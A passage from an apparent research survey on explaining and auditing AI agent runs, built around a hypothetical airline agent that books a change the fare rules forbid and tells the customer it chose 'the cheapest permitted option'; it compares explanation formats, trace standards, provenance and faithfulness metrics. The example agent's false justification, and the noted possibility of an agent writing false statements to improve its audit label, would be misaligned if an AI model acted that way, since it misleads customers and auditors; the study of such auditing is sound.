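The airline needs the third row, which identifies both the problem and the step. But the method as tested would probably not produce it. In their experiments, Vineis and colleagues drew up the whole list of requirements from the user's goal at the start, and the customer did not mention fare rules. Their fixed list of observation types also has no entry for the system prompt, which contains the policy. Without the third row, every label in the report is reassuring. The framework allows new requirements to be added during a run, so an airline could add its policy, but it would have to know to do this.

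Even with the third row, the report can't record that "basic economy" contradicts the requirement, because it can only mark evidence as open or satisfied. This agent looked up the fare class, yet it gets the same "ungrounded" label as an agent that never did.

The label can also improve because the agent wrote something false. If the agent had written "this fare allows changes" before booking, that sentence would count as internal evidence and the label would become "self grounded", which counts as agreement. The agent's behaviour would match what it had written, but the statement would be false and the airline would still have an invalid booking.

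### Claims that software can check

Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, propose something much smaller, for agents that have to justify themselves to other agents. Their artifact is a pair

r = (c, t)

where c is a set of claims in fixed fields and t is a short explanatory text. In their simulation, a trader agent proposes a trade and a risk manager agent accepts or rejects it. The trader fills in four claims: its intent (for instance, to hedge or to speculate), whether the risk is within the limit, whether the net delta (the position's exposure to price movements) is within bounds, and its confidence. The risk manager audits some proposals at random and may check only some of the claims. The text supplies context, but the decision depends on the claims.

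In borderline cases, approvals collapsed when the trader gave no explanation and recovered when it submitted the artifact. Some of this result comes from the simulation's rules, which include instructions for the risk manager to reject ambiguous proposals that lack checkable claims. Comparing the full artifact with no explanation also can't separate the benefit of checkable claims from the benefit of giving any explanation.

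As a format, though, the pair suits the flight run well. The agent might submit

c = {fare class: basic economy; change permitted: yes; extra cost: $50}

t = "the cheapest permitted option"

The vague word "permitted" now has its own field, and software with access to the fare rules can reject it. This works only if the airline chose that field and the audit checks it. A checker that picks one of the three claims at random has a one in three chance of picking this one. Some claims, such as those about intent, are harder to check. The simulation generates the trader's true intent, so the researchers know whether a stated intent is honest, but an airline has no such record for its agent.

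*Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (2026) applies a similar idea before each tool call. The agent fills in fields for the tool, the reason for choosing it, the intended operation, the policy basis and the risk. A server compares these fields with facts it holds itself. If the agent understates the risk, the call goes to review, and the agent's figure can never lower the server's own rating. A readable summary may accompany the fields, but it does not affect whether the call goes through.

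The flight agent would have had to name a rule that allowed the change. The current policy contains no such rule, so the server could have blocked the booking. To do this, the server needs the fare rule in machine-readable form. An airline that has the rule in that form could also put the check directly in the booking tool.

### Fields that other formats add

Two proposals would give contrary evidence the place it lacks in the structured report. *TRACE* (2026) structures a record as an argument, with a claim, premises, warrants that connect the premises to the claim, and evidence. Its audit lists any unresolved *defeaters* (considerations that would undermine the claim) and gives a verdict. For the flight run, the claim would be "this ticket can move to 18:00" and the basic-economy rule would be an unresolved defeater. Wang and colleagues want future formats to link claims and evidence through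 relations that include "support", "contradict" and "invalidate", which would also record contrary evidence but with less structure.

Rejected alternatives are easier to record when software makes the choice. *Brain API* (2026) describes a control system that ranks candidate actions and takes the highest-ranked one that passes the policy. Its "decision artifact" stores the candidates, so an auditor can reproduce the choice from the artifact alone. In the paper's own test, an auditor could answer all six questions from the artifact, but only two from the log of an ordinary admission checker, which accepts or rejects one proposed action at a time. However, two of the six questions were about alternatives, which such a checker never receives. The flight agent's model leaves no ranking to recheck.

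*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a record that includes the specific policy clauses that produced each decision, which can be more useful than a list of guardrails that fired. The record also links to those of the parent agent and the tools further down the chain. An auditor who found no clause on fare changes in the flight record would at least know that the control software had not applied one.

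Several formats also record human involvement. Solozobov's Decision Event Schema, which *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) summarises, has six groups of fields: the decision's context, its logic, its boundary with other systems, indicators of its quality, human overrides, and timing. Under this schema, a trace is adequate only if someone can reconstruct both the decision and its context from it. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) describes a format that stores the arguments for a decision, their scores before and after human review, and an entry for every human edit. If a clerk had approved the flight change, the packets and the structured report would have no dedicated field for that approval.

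A single form with all these fields would be very long, and most of it would be empty for a four-step run. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) argues that systems can exchange evidence without one universal schema. It uses signed records with extensions for particular purposes, so a decision record can add the arguments, dissent and uncertainty behind the decision. This seems more realistic than a single packet for the customer, the developer and the auditor, as long as the common part includes the policy and a way to record evidence against what the agent did.

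| Point | What the proposals share | Where they conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | An explanation needs links to records or to facts that someone can check | Chaduvula and colleagues accept the trace as the explanation; Vineis and colleagues treat it as raw material |
| Agent's own words | They can be part of the record | Vineis and colleagues count them as internal evidence; Raza and colleagues treat them as hypotheses; Bańka and Chudziak give the free text no weight in the decision |
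| Checking | An explanation should not rest on its wording alone | Rubric flags and replay, signatures and plan agreement, pointers into the trace, or random audits of claims |
| Timing | Recording has to begin before anyone asks for an explanation | Raza and colleagues check the packet at the end; *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* checks before each tool call |
| Alternatives | Readers may ask what else the agent could have done | Raza and colleagues and *Brain API* record them; the structured report has no field for them |
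| Contrary evidence | Unsupported actions should be visible | *TRACE* lists defeaters; the structured report has only "open" and "satisfied" |
| Policy | Rules can be part of the explanation | Guardrails that fired, exact clauses, or only the requirements in the user's request |
| One format or many | Different systems should be able to exchange records | Raza and colleagues want a standard packet; *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* wants a common core with extensions |

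## What must the underlying record contain, and do existing trace formats supply it?

Every packet and report in the previous section depends on a record that the scaffold makes while the agent runs. If the scaffold didn't log the fare class, no explanation format can recover it. Existing trace formats can store most of what an explanation of the flight run needs, but recording much of it is optional, and the best-known format omits the most useful parts by default.

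### The minimum record

An item belongs in the minimum record if some question about the run can't be answered without it. Seven items pass this test for the flight change or a slight variation on it.

| Item | Question that needs it |
|---|---|
| Exact text the model received at each step, and what the scaffold cut or summarised | Did the model have the basic-economy rule when it booked? |
| Tools on offer, with their descriptions | Could the agent have passed the customer to a human clerk? Did the booking tool's description wrongly promise a fare check? |
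| Arguments and results of tool calls | Did the lookup return "basic economy" before the agent booked? |
| Memory reads and writes | Did an old note about flexible tickets mislead the agent, and where did the note come from? |
| Model version and sampling settings | If the agent declines in a rerun, is that due to the repair, a new model or chance? |
| Messages between agents | If a second agent checked the fare, did it report wrongly, or did the booking agent ignore it? |
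| Links between items | If the agent searched twice, which search supplied the $290 fare? |

*Sampling settings*, such as the temperature, control how randomly the model chooses its words. Even recording all of them doesn't guarantee an identical rerun. Some providers accept a seed for the random choices, but OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* describes requests with the same seed only as "more likely" to return the same result.

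The first item is the easiest to get wrong because a scaffold may shorten long tool outputs or replace old messages with a summary, and the saved conversation may not show these edits.

Raza and colleagues also want agents to expose their beliefs and plans. A scaffold can log those only if the agent writes them down, in which case the record already contains them as model output.

### OpenTelemetry and its nested spans

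OpenTelemetry is an open-source project for monitoring software. Its basic unit is the *span*, a timed record of one operation, with named fields and usually a pointer to a parent span. According to Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026), the project set up a group for generative AI in April 2024 to standardise records of model calls, and later extended this to agents and tools. The spans from an agent's run form a tree, with one span for the whole run and a span beneath it for each model call and tool call.

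In simplified form, the booking in the flight run would look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "execute_tool book_flight",
  "kind": "INTERNAL",
  "parent": "invoke_agent airline-agent",
  "attributes": {
    "gen_ai.operation.name": "execute_tool",
    "gen_ai.tool.name": "book_flight",
    "gen_ai.tool.call.arguments": {"flight": "18:00"},
    "gen_ai.tool.call.result": "Booking confirmed"
  }
}
```

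The last two fields, the arguments and the result, appear only where privacy policies permit. Every model-call span must include the names of the operation and the provider, and the requested model if it is available. The sampling settings are "recommended", and so is the exact version of the model that answered. In Greptime's example, "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" answers a request for "gpt-4o". The messages, system instructions and tool definitions are all opt-in, and OpenTelemetry advises against recording tool definitions by default because they can be large.

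With the defaults, the airline would learn that the agent looked up a reservation, then searched, then booked, and how long each step took. The record would not contain "basic economy", the $290 price or the policy, so nobody could use it to check the agent's claim about "the cheapest permitted option", even for trace faithfulness.

The defaults are reasonable because prompts and messages often contain personal data. The convention also lets teams store the text separately, under its own access rules, and keep only a reference to it in the span. Greptime reports that most teams end up doing this in production.

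Even if an airline turns on every recording option, it may not be able to tell why text is missing from a recorded prompt. The convention lets logging software shorten the recorded messages, and the fields for a model call include none that marks a cut. If the basic-economy rule is missing, either the scaffold removed it before the model saw the prompt, which would explain the booking, or the logger removed it afterwards, in which case the model saw the rule and the booking is still unexplained.

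The convention is also still changing. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved it to a separate repository in June 2026, and that as of 21 August it was still marked as in development and had no official release. Logging software that already uses an older version is supposed to keep using it unless the user switches, so two teams using OpenTelemetry may produce different records.

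OpenInference, a convention from the monitoring company Arize, uses the same kind of tree and has dedicated fields for a model call's messages, available tools and sampling settings. In a forum question, *Expanding Input Messages Beyond LLMs in OpenTelemetry Spans*, a user complains that the message fields cover model calls but not agents, though a forum question is weak evidence of what the convention allows.

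### ATIF and its list of steps

The Agent Trajectory Interchange Format (ATIF) comes from Harbor, a framework for running and testing agents. Harbor's *Agent Trajectory Format (ATIF)* describes it as a format for debugging, visualisation and training, and lists converters for several coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex. A run is a numbered list of steps, and each step comes from the system, the user or the agent. An agent step keeps the reasoning, the tool call and the result together. If step 1 holds the policy and step 2 the customer's request, the booking is step 5:

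```json
{
  "step_id": 5,
  "source": "agent",
  "message": "Booking the 18:00 flight.",
  "reasoning_content": "Both flights are within budget and the later one is cheaper, so book it.",
  "tool_calls": [{
    "tool_call_id": "call_3",
    "function_name": "book_flight",
    "arguments": {"flight": "18:00"}
  }],
  "observation": {
    "results": [{
      "source_call_id": "call_3",
      "content": "Booking confirmed"
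    }]
  }
}
```

This is much closer to what a reader needs, but the step doesn't contain the prompt that led to it. A reader has to rebuild the prompt from the earlier steps, which works only if the scaffold sent all of them to the model. ATIF has an optional field for the prompt's token IDs, the numbers that encode the exact text, which would show exactly what the model received. The format can also mark a summary. In a sample record from the Go programming-language project, a system step records that the scaffold summarised the context and links to a separate record of the summarising.

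The field list in the ATIF package by Go (2026) makes tool definitions optional and has no dedicated field for temperature or memory operations. Temperature and memory operations therefore have to go into a free-form field called "extra", where two teams could easily name them differently.

Harbor's validator checks points of form, such as whether the steps are numbered consecutively and whether results refer to real calls. None of its listed checks requires a system message, so a flight record without the policy would pass.

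What the file records also depends on the software that writes it. The exporter in NVIDIA's *Module atif* takes tool calls from the model's output and skips the event that marks the start of a tool's execution. The file would therefore show the call as the model wrote it, even if the scaffold had changed the reservation number before executing the call.

Reloading a run loses information, although Letta (2026) describes ATIF as intended for "full-fidelity replay". Harbor's *Loading trajectories* warns that the conversion may omit system messages and does not restore files in the sandbox, the closed environment where the agent works. The system message in the flight run contains the policy, so a developer who reloaded the run to test a repair might be testing an agent that had never seen the policy, unless the scaffold supplied it again. The airline would also have to reset its database to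 its state before the booking.

ATIF has changed quickly, and its versions are not all compatible. Harbor's page lists v1.4 as current, while NVIDIA's *nat.atif* implements v1.7, which rejects some links to other agents' runs that v1.6 accepted. The unofficial PyPI package *atif* already implements v1.8.

The Agent Data Protocol, from 2025, also represents a run as a list of actions and observations. It was designed to merge training datasets with incompatible layouts, so it mainly records what agents did and saw, and has few places for the settings and links that an auditor needs.

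### PROV and its graph of links

PROV is a 2013 standard from the web standards body W3C for recording where data came from. Its nodes are entities (such as a file or a search result), activities, and agents, which in PROV can be any person, organisation or program that bears responsibility. Named relations connect the nodes: an activity *used* an entity, an entity *was generated by* an activity, and one entity *was derived from* another. PROV-AGENT, a 2025 extension, adds types for prompts, model calls, responses and tools, so that a language-model agent's work can be recorded in the same graph as the rest of a workflow.

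In the flight run, an auditor could start at the new ticket and follow the links back through the booking and the model call to the search that returned the $290 fare. This design is the best of the five for questions about origin. But a "used" link means little more than that the information was available. A model call uses its whole prompt, so the graph would link the call to the fare class and the policy as well, whether or not they affected its output.

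In the table below, "no field" means the format has no dedicated place for the item, although most formats allow free-form additions.

| Item | OpenTelemetry | OpenInference | ATIF | Agent Data Protocol | PROV-AGENT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text the model received | Opt-in | Message fields | Rebuilt from steps; token IDs optional | Rebuilt from steps | Prompt is a node |
| Cuts and summaries | No field | No field | Summaries can be marked | No field | Can be modelled as derivation |
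| Tools on offer | Opt-in | Field | Optional | No field | Can be added as nodes |
| Arguments and results | Where privacy policy permits | Fields | Fields | Fields | Nodes |
| Memory | Retrieval span for reads | Retrieved documents | No field | No field | Can be added as nodes |
| Model and settings | Recommended | Fields | Model optional; no field for temperature | No field | Model is a node; settings can be attached |
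| Messages between agents | Nested agent spans | Nested agent spans | Links to subagents' runs | No field | Can be added as nodes |
| Links between items | Parent spans | Parent spans | Call IDs | Order of steps | Named relations |

An airline could probably produce the whole minimum record today by using OpenTelemetry with every opt-in field switched on and adding its own fields for cuts and memory. Other people's software would be able to read only part of that record.

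### Is provenance the missing infrastructure?

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* that such records are needed to assign responsibility as well as to explain runs. When an agent does harm, its developer, the makers of its tools and the firm that deployed it can all blame each other, because each component may have passed its own review and only the combination failed. Hu and colleagues want explicit provenance that measures how much each party contributed and ties those measurements to verified records of the run. They also want the system to produce it continuously, so that someone can stop a run before the harm is irreversible.

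They define the causal contribution of party p as

κ(p, ω, τ) = Pr[ω | τ] − Pr[ω | τ₋ₚ]

where ω is the harm, τ is the trajectory and τ₋ₚ is the same trajectory with p's decisions removed or neutralised. In the flight run, ω is the forbidden booking, which did happen, so the first term is 1. If the tool's maker had built in a fare check, the booking would have failed, so the maker's κ is 1 − 0 = 1. If a more careful model would have declined, the model's developer also has a κ of 1.

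Hu and colleagues then divide responsibility in proportion to κ among the parties who could reasonably have foreseen the harm. Any remainder goes to institutions that could have closed the gap, for instance through standards or certification. But their definitions don't determine how large the remainder is. The tool's maker and the model's developer could bear 50% each, or 30% each with 40% for institutions, and both splits satisfy every stated condition.

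The measure also fails when either of two faults would have caused the bad outcome on its own. Suppose the scaffold had cut the rule from the prompt, and the model would have ignored the rule anyway. Restoring the rule alone would not have prevented the booking, and neither would replacing the model alone. Both parties therefore get a κ of 0, although repairing both faults would have prevented it. Shapley values would give each of them half, but computing them would take many more replays.

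Hu and colleagues call κ a "theoretical anchor rather than a directly observed quantity". Estimating it requires rerunning the agent with one component changed. A good record makes that rerun possible but doesn't replace it. Judging foreseeability also requires evidence from outside the run, such as what the tool's maker had told the airline about missing checks.

Their experiments test the narrower question of whether trained monitors can estimate the risk that a run will fail from the steps taken so far. On four agent benchmarks, the monitors did substantially better than random scoring and than language models not trained for the task. Hu and colleagues take this as evidence that causal contribution can be estimated during a run. But a monitor can predict a failure without identifying who caused it. The trace classifiers of Gill and colleagues have the same limitation.

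One of their own examples shows the gap. On WebArena, a web-browsing benchmark, the monitor assigns a risk of 0.51 to runs in which the agent has typed a badly aimed search query. The monitor produces only this number, and Hu and colleagues themselves trace the state to a skill developer who failed to limit what the agent may retrieve. Vineis and colleagues agree that provenance is important but point out that the approach has been tried only on a proof of concept.

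Hu and colleagues consider the objection that all this recording is expensive and favours large firms. They reply that a lack of trust, not a lack of records, holds back adoption, and support this with business surveys and an analogy with self-driving cars. Their reply leaves open whether detailed records would produce that trust.

The weaker version of their claim seems right, because the airline can't divide the blame for the flight change without knowing whether the rule reached the model. The stronger version, that provenance makes responsibility computable, needs a better formula and experiments that alter components and measure the effect.

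### What no format can supply

Some material would be missing even if the airline switched on every option, because providers often return only a summary of a model's reasoning, or none of it. OpenTelemetry can record how many tokens the reasoning took, and ATIF has a field for the text, but neither can recover what the provider withheld. ATIF also has no dedicated marker to show whether the text is complete or a summary. If the flight agent produced 900 tokens of reasoning and the provider returned only "Compared two flights and chose the cheaper one", the airline couldn't tell whether the model had written about the fare class and dismissed it, or had never mentioned it. The full text would show which, though it wouldn't prove what caused the booking. If the provider keeps the text, an auditor could obtain it with the provider's cooperation, without any change to the format.

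Logging software also records only what passes through it. If an agent runs a script, the record may hold the command and the printed output but not the files the script changed or the websites it contacted. This gap is also common when agents use tools on other companies' servers, which many reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). By default, the agent and the server produce two unconnected traces. OpenTelemetry has a convention for joining them, but both sides have to pass on the trace's identifier, and an outside supplier of fare searches may not do so.

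Alternatives that the agent never wrote down leave almost no evidence. ATIF can store the log-probability of each token the model produced. A low value suggests the model could well have written something else, but doesn't show what. The airline could rerun the booking step 100 times from the same prompt and count how often the agent declines. This would estimate how likely the agent was to decline, but wouldn't show whether it considered declining in the original run.

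Long runs create a storage problem, because the model receives the history again at every step. If a run has 500 steps, each adds 1,000 tokens and the scaffold cuts nothing, then saving the full prompt every time takes

1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 500) ≈ 125 million tokens

Saving each item once, with a list of pointers for each prompt, takes about 500,000 tokens plus the pointers. The manifest in *Agent libOS* works roughly like this. Letta designed its format for agents that read their own past sessions. The format saves space by dropping detail, so it cannot replace the full record. A record can also be lost before anyone saves it. According to NVIDIA's *Advanced Guide*, the company's ATIF exporter holds events in the running process until someone requests the file, so a crash could destroy the record of a run that particularly needs explaining.

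With many agents, the order of events can be uncertain. Suppose one agent looks up a customer's reservation, a second agent changes it, and the first then books using what it read earlier. Each agent's record would look normal. A reader would have to merge the two records by time to find the problem, but timestamps are optional in ATIF.

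## When is an explanation of a run faithful?

A complete record would let the airline check much of what the flight agent told its customer, but it would not settle what "faithful" means. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark for the reasoning of language models, notes that researchers have not agreed on a definition. The definitions in use compare an explanation with the trace, with what happens when someone alters the cited reason, with a reader's predictions, or with the model's internal computation. The flight agent's word "cheapest" agrees with the trace but does badly in a hypothetical test where someone changes the price.

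### Support in the trace

The simplest definition treats an explanation as a list of claims:

trace faithfulness = (claims that the trace supports) / (all claims in the explanation)

"The cheapest permitted option" contains two claims. The trace supports "cheapest" but not "permitted", so the score is 0.5. The agent could raise the score to 0.75 without correcting the false claim by adding that the flight leaves at 18:00 and costs $290.

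The score therefore needs a counterpart for what the explanation leaves out:

coverage = (relevant events that the explanation reports) / (all relevant events)

If the relevant events are the fare class, the ban on changes, the price comparison and the booking, the agent's phrase covers the last two and scores 0.5.

Vineis and colleagues use a coverage score to compare their structured reports with versions that human annotators wrote from the same traces. The score is the number of requirements a report gets right, summed over all steps, divided by the number in the human version. One wrong entry or pointer makes a requirement count as missed, but the formula doesn't penalize extra, invented entries. For narratives, they use a single three-point faithfulness rating that covers unsupported claims, omissions and distortions. The airline therefore can't tell from a middling rating whether the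 narrative made something up or left something out.

### Altering the cited reason

Causal faithfulness depends on whether the cited reason made a difference. Let a be the action, r the reason and r′ an altered version of it. In Judea Pearl's notation, do(r) means that someone sets r deliberately instead of waiting to observe it. The effect of the reason is

P(a | do(r)) − P(a | do(r′))

For "cheapest", a is booking the 18:00 flight, r is its price of $290 and r′ is a price of $330. The new price is still within the customer's limit of $340, but it is above the $310 for the 15:00 flight, so an agent that wanted the cheaper flight would switch. Suppose the airline reruns the booking step 20 times at each price, and the agent picks 18:00 in 18 runs at the old price and 16 at the new one:

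18/20 − 16/20 = 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1

With so few reruns, the true effect could be zero or about 0.3 (a later section covers how many reruns such a test needs). Even an effect of 0.3 would leave most of the choice unexplained, so although the flight was the cheapest, that is a poor explanation of why the agent booked it.

The figure of 0.1 applies only to this pair of prices. At $900 the agent might well drop the 18:00 flight, which would suggest that it respects the budget, not that it compares fares. Anyone who reports a causal effect should therefore say which alternative they compared against.

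Researchers also disagree about what to alter. Some change the facts in the prompt. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) inserts a factor and records whether the decision changes and whether the explanation mentions the factor. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) checks whether the concepts that most affect a model's answers are the ones its explanations mention.

Others change what the model wrote and leave the facts alone. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) has a model write an intermediate document, such as a checklist, and then replaces it with an edited version that implies a definite new decision. *LIFT* (2025) scores a reasoning step by altering it and measuring how far the log-probability of the original answer falls. *Project Ariadne* (2026) applies this approach to agents by replacing one thought with a contradictory one, letting the agent regenerate everything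 after it, and comparing the final answers.

The two approaches could give opposite results in the flight run. Suppose the agent wrote "the later one is cheaper, so book it" just before the booking. If someone changes this note to favour the earlier flight, the agent may follow it, because the note is part of its prompt. The note would have a large effect on the booking, even if the agent would have written a note favouring the 18:00 flight at either price.

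*RFEval* alters the reasoning and checks for consistency. To pass, the reasoning, explanation and answer must take the same side before and after the alteration, and the alteration must change the position of the reasoning or the answer. The flight agent would fail if someone inserted "this fare can't be changed" into its reasoning and it then booked without comment.

A causally faithful explanation can still contradict the facts. If the flight agent had come to believe from an old memory note that the ticket was flexible, the explanation "the ticket was flexible" would contradict the lookup result but still identify what made the agent book. In *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026), a definition of faithfulness based on interventions implies one based on consistency, but only because the intervention-based definition also requires the reasoning step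 to be correct.

### Predicting what the agent will do

An explanation should also help its reader predict the agent. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, give the usual formula for this *simulatability*:

simulatability = accuracy(y | x, ε) − accuracy(y | x)

Here x is the situation, y is what the model does, and ε is the explanation. The accuracy is how often a reader, human or machine, predicts y correctly.

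A reader who has been told "the cheapest option" would expect the agent to book the 15:00 flight once the other costs $330. If the four runs that didn't pick 18:00 all picked 15:00, this reader is right in 4 of 20 runs, while a coin toss would be right half the time. The explanation's simulatability is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, so the reader would predict better without it.

"It books the later flight" and "it books the last flight in the list" would both score 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, because the 18:00 flight is both the later one and the last one listed. The airline would have to reverse the list to find out which explanation is right. A high score is weak evidence for an explanation if the test cases don't distinguish it from its rivals.

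*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) uses prediction to help score explanations of how simulated self-driving cars behave. A language model queries the simulator, for instance by removing another car and checking how the self-driving car then behaves, and writes an explanation from the results. An outside language model then uses the explanation to predict the car's goal and next action. This is cheaper than recruiting people, but the score partly reflects information about driving from the outside model's training.

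A deeper problem with judging explanations by how well their users do is that unfaithful explanations can also help users. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the model worked.

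### A match with the internal computation

The strictest definition requires an explanation to match how the model computed its action. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) applies this definition to robots that write out reasoning before they move. It calls a robot's policy mechanistically faithful if the written reasoning mediates the action, meaning that the robot's observations affect its actions only through that reasoning.

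The flight agent would probably fail this test. When the model writes the booking call, its prompt contains its own note, the raw search results, the policy and the customer's messages. Any of the last three can affect the call without passing through the note.

Outsiders can't check whether an explanation meets the definition either. *RFEval* argues that a truly faithful account would require interpreting things like every activation in the model, and uses a behavioural test instead. Causal abstraction, which a later section covers, is a less demanding way to connect an explanation's terms to the model's internal states.

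| Definition | What it measures | "It was the cheapest" |
|---|---|---|
| Trace faithfulness | Share of claims that the trace supports | Supported: $290 against $310 |
| Causal faithfulness | P(a \| do(r)) − P(a \| do(r′)) | Weak: about 0.1 |
| Simulatability | Gain in a reader's accuracy | Harmful: −0.3 |
| Match with internal computation | Whether a price comparison inside the model led to the booking | Unknown without access to the model |

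### Degrees instead of a verdict

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers should stop treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation approximates the model's reasoning and loses information, so the two must differ on some inputs, and critics can find a counterexample to any method. Jacovi and Goldberg call a strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and want criteria for when a method is faithful enough to use, either on particular models and tasks or in particular regions of the input space.

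This is convincing for a method that explains thousands of outputs, but less so for one sentence about one run, because "the lookup returned basic economy" is simply true. For a single run, the matters of degree are how much the explanation covers and how strongly each cited reason affected the action.

If faithfulness comes in degrees, the airline also has to decide how much is enough. The customer may be happy with a rough account of how the agent compared flights. But an auditor needs to know whether the ban on changes reached the model, and a summary that is 90% accurate may still be wrong about that.

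### Do the metrics agree?

Nobody has a list of an agent's true reasons to check explanations against. People can't write one from their own judgement, because anyone who understood the model that well wouldn't need the explanation, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out. They conclude that human ratings measure how plausible an explanation is rather than how faithful it is. Knowing the right answer to the task doesn't help, since wrong decisions need faithful explanations as much as right ones do.

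Zaman and Srivastava got round this by planting the reasons. They made one version of a model believe a false fact, such as that Berlin is the capital of France, and another version believe that London is. Both should answer "no" when asked whether Paris is the capital, but "because Berlin is" is faithful only to the first version. (This also undermines an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg found behind many existing tests, that models with the same outputs share the same reasoning.) A good metric F should score the faithful explanation u above the unfaithful one v, and a metric's *diagnosticity* is the share of pairs Z for which it does:

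D(F) = (1/|Z|) · Σ 1[F(u) > F(v)]

They tested seven metrics on four tasks and two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Every metric failed to score significantly above 0.5, their score for random guessing, in at least one of the eight combinations of task and model. The most reliable metric, which rewords the model's reasoning and checks whether the answer stays the same, scored above 0.5 in all eight, but significantly above it in only five. Another metric replaces the reasoning with dots and measures how much the model's support for its answer falls. On fact-checking questions, it identified the right explanation in 82% of pairs for Qwen and 28% for Gemma.

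The worst scores are weaker evidence against the metrics than they seem. A metric that inserts random words into the input scored 0.000 everywhere, but it gives only yes-or-no results, and the formula counts every tie as a failure. When Zaman and Srivastava replaced the yes-or-no version of one metric with a continuous one, its score on fact-checking rose from 0.030 to 0.752. The planted beliefs also took hold poorly in a task involving analogies, but they took hold well in fact-checking, so the gap between Qwen and Gemma on fact-checking is a real concern.

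*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) compared two faithfulness metrics on explanations that models wrote for their own answers. The first rewrites the explanation to support a different answer and checks whether the model follows it. The second averages a similar test with two others: whether questions generated from the explanation can be answered from it, and whether the model detects when important words are missing from the input. The two metrics gave conflicting labels to about half of the explanations.

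That figure needs some care, because of how the labels came about. For the averaged metric, Dhaini and colleagues labelled the top quarter of each dataset faithful and the rest unfaithful. If the other metric labels a share p faithful and the two are unrelated, they will disagree on

0.25(1 − p) + 0.75p = 0.25 + 0.5p

of the explanations, which is half when p is 0.5. If p is 0.75, they must disagree on at least half, even if they rank the explanations in exactly the same order. The labels are clearly not interchangeable, as Dhaini and colleagues conclude, but their figure doesn't show how often the metrics would disagree about which of two explanations is better.

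Both studies used models from 2024 and examined explanations of single answers. Newer models may score differently, but researchers will still need to say which definition of faithfulness a score is meant to measure.

### Several causes, each sufficient

Suppose the flight agent also had a memory note that this customer prefers evenings, and that either the low price or the note alone was enough to make it book the 18:00 flight. In the replay test that Raza and colleagues describe, a component is causal if altering it changes the outcome. Altering only the price or only the note would not change the booking, so neither is a cause on this test. Hu and colleagues' formula gave two sufficient faults a κ of 0 each for the same reason.

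Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's theory of *actual causation* was built for such cases. It starts from a causal model, a set of variables with equations for how they depend on each other. Here the equation is

B = P ∨ N

where B is the booking, P is the low price, N is the note and ∨ means "or". A fact is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The fact and the outcome both occurred.
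2. Under some allowed setting of the other variables, changing the fact changes the outcome.
3. No smaller part of the fact would do.

Versions of the theory differ in which settings they allow. The 2005 version lets us suppose that the note is missing, as long as the agent would still book at the low price. Without the note, raising the price stops the booking, so the low price is a cause. The note is a cause by the same reasoning. Halpern's 2015 revision lets us hold other variables only at their actual values, which makes the low price and the note two parts of one cause. Both versions support the sensible explanation to the airline that the price and the note each favoured the 18:00 flight and either would have been enough.

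The theory is also useful when the scaffold has a fallback. Suppose a search tool returned the 18:00 flight, and if it had failed, the scaffold would have called a backup tool that returned the same flight. Deleting the first tool's result in a replay triggers the backup, and the agent books the same flight. But if the replay blocks the backup, because it never ran in the original run, the agent doesn't book the flight, and the first tool's result counts as a cause. The trace shows which tools did not run, and therefore which ones to block.

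The drawback is that a language-model agent doesn't come with equations, so someone has to choose the variables and then estimate from reruns how the agent responds to combinations of them. As with Shapley values, the number of combinations doubles with each variable added.

### Chance within a single run

Halpern and Pearl's equations give a definite outcome, while the flight agent may make different choices when given the same prompt. The effect of 0.1 is an average over such choices, but the customer is asking about one run.

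Suppose the airline could fix the random draws in each of 20 runs and try both prices with the same draws. As before, 18 runs book the 18:00 flight at $290 and 16 book it at $330. Only two runs don't book it at $290, so at most two of the 16 can be among them, and between 14 and 16 runs book it at both prices. The price therefore made the difference in two to four of the 18 bookings at $290.

More ordinary reruns would give better estimates of the two rates, but they wouldn't show what the same draws would have produced at the other price. So the airline can tell the customer that the price rarely matters to this agent, but not whether it mattered this time.

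### Prompts the model would never meet

Every causal test puts the model in a situation that did not happen, and some of these situations would never happen. Zaman and Srivastava note that cutting off a model's reasoning partway can leave an incomplete or nonsensical sentence. If the model then becomes less sure of its answer, it may be reacting to the broken text rather than to the missing reasoning. *LIFT* takes its replacement statements from arithmetic equations and Wikidata facts, which could look odd in the middle of an agent's plan.

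Changing $290 to $330 is harmless, since search results often contain such prices. Changing "basic economy" to "flexible" is riskier because the reservation might still contain a line that forbids changes, and an agent that declines may be responding to that contradiction.

Zaman and Srivastava recommend tests that keep the text natural, such as rewording. Rewording avoids broken sentences, but it leaves the reason in place, so it can't show what the agent would do without that reason. A better option for the airline is to change the fare class in a test copy of its database and rerun the agent from the lookup, so that every later item in the run is consistent with the change.

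### Which level to explain

Three explanations of why the agent booked the 18:00 flight could all be true: the flight was available, the agent was following a plan to find and book a later flight, and it put the customer's request above the airline's policy. *Explaining Agent Intentions* (Montese, 2026) describes a "ladder of intentions" that runs from the designer's intentions down to the executed action. Each level causes the one below it and has its own why-questions.

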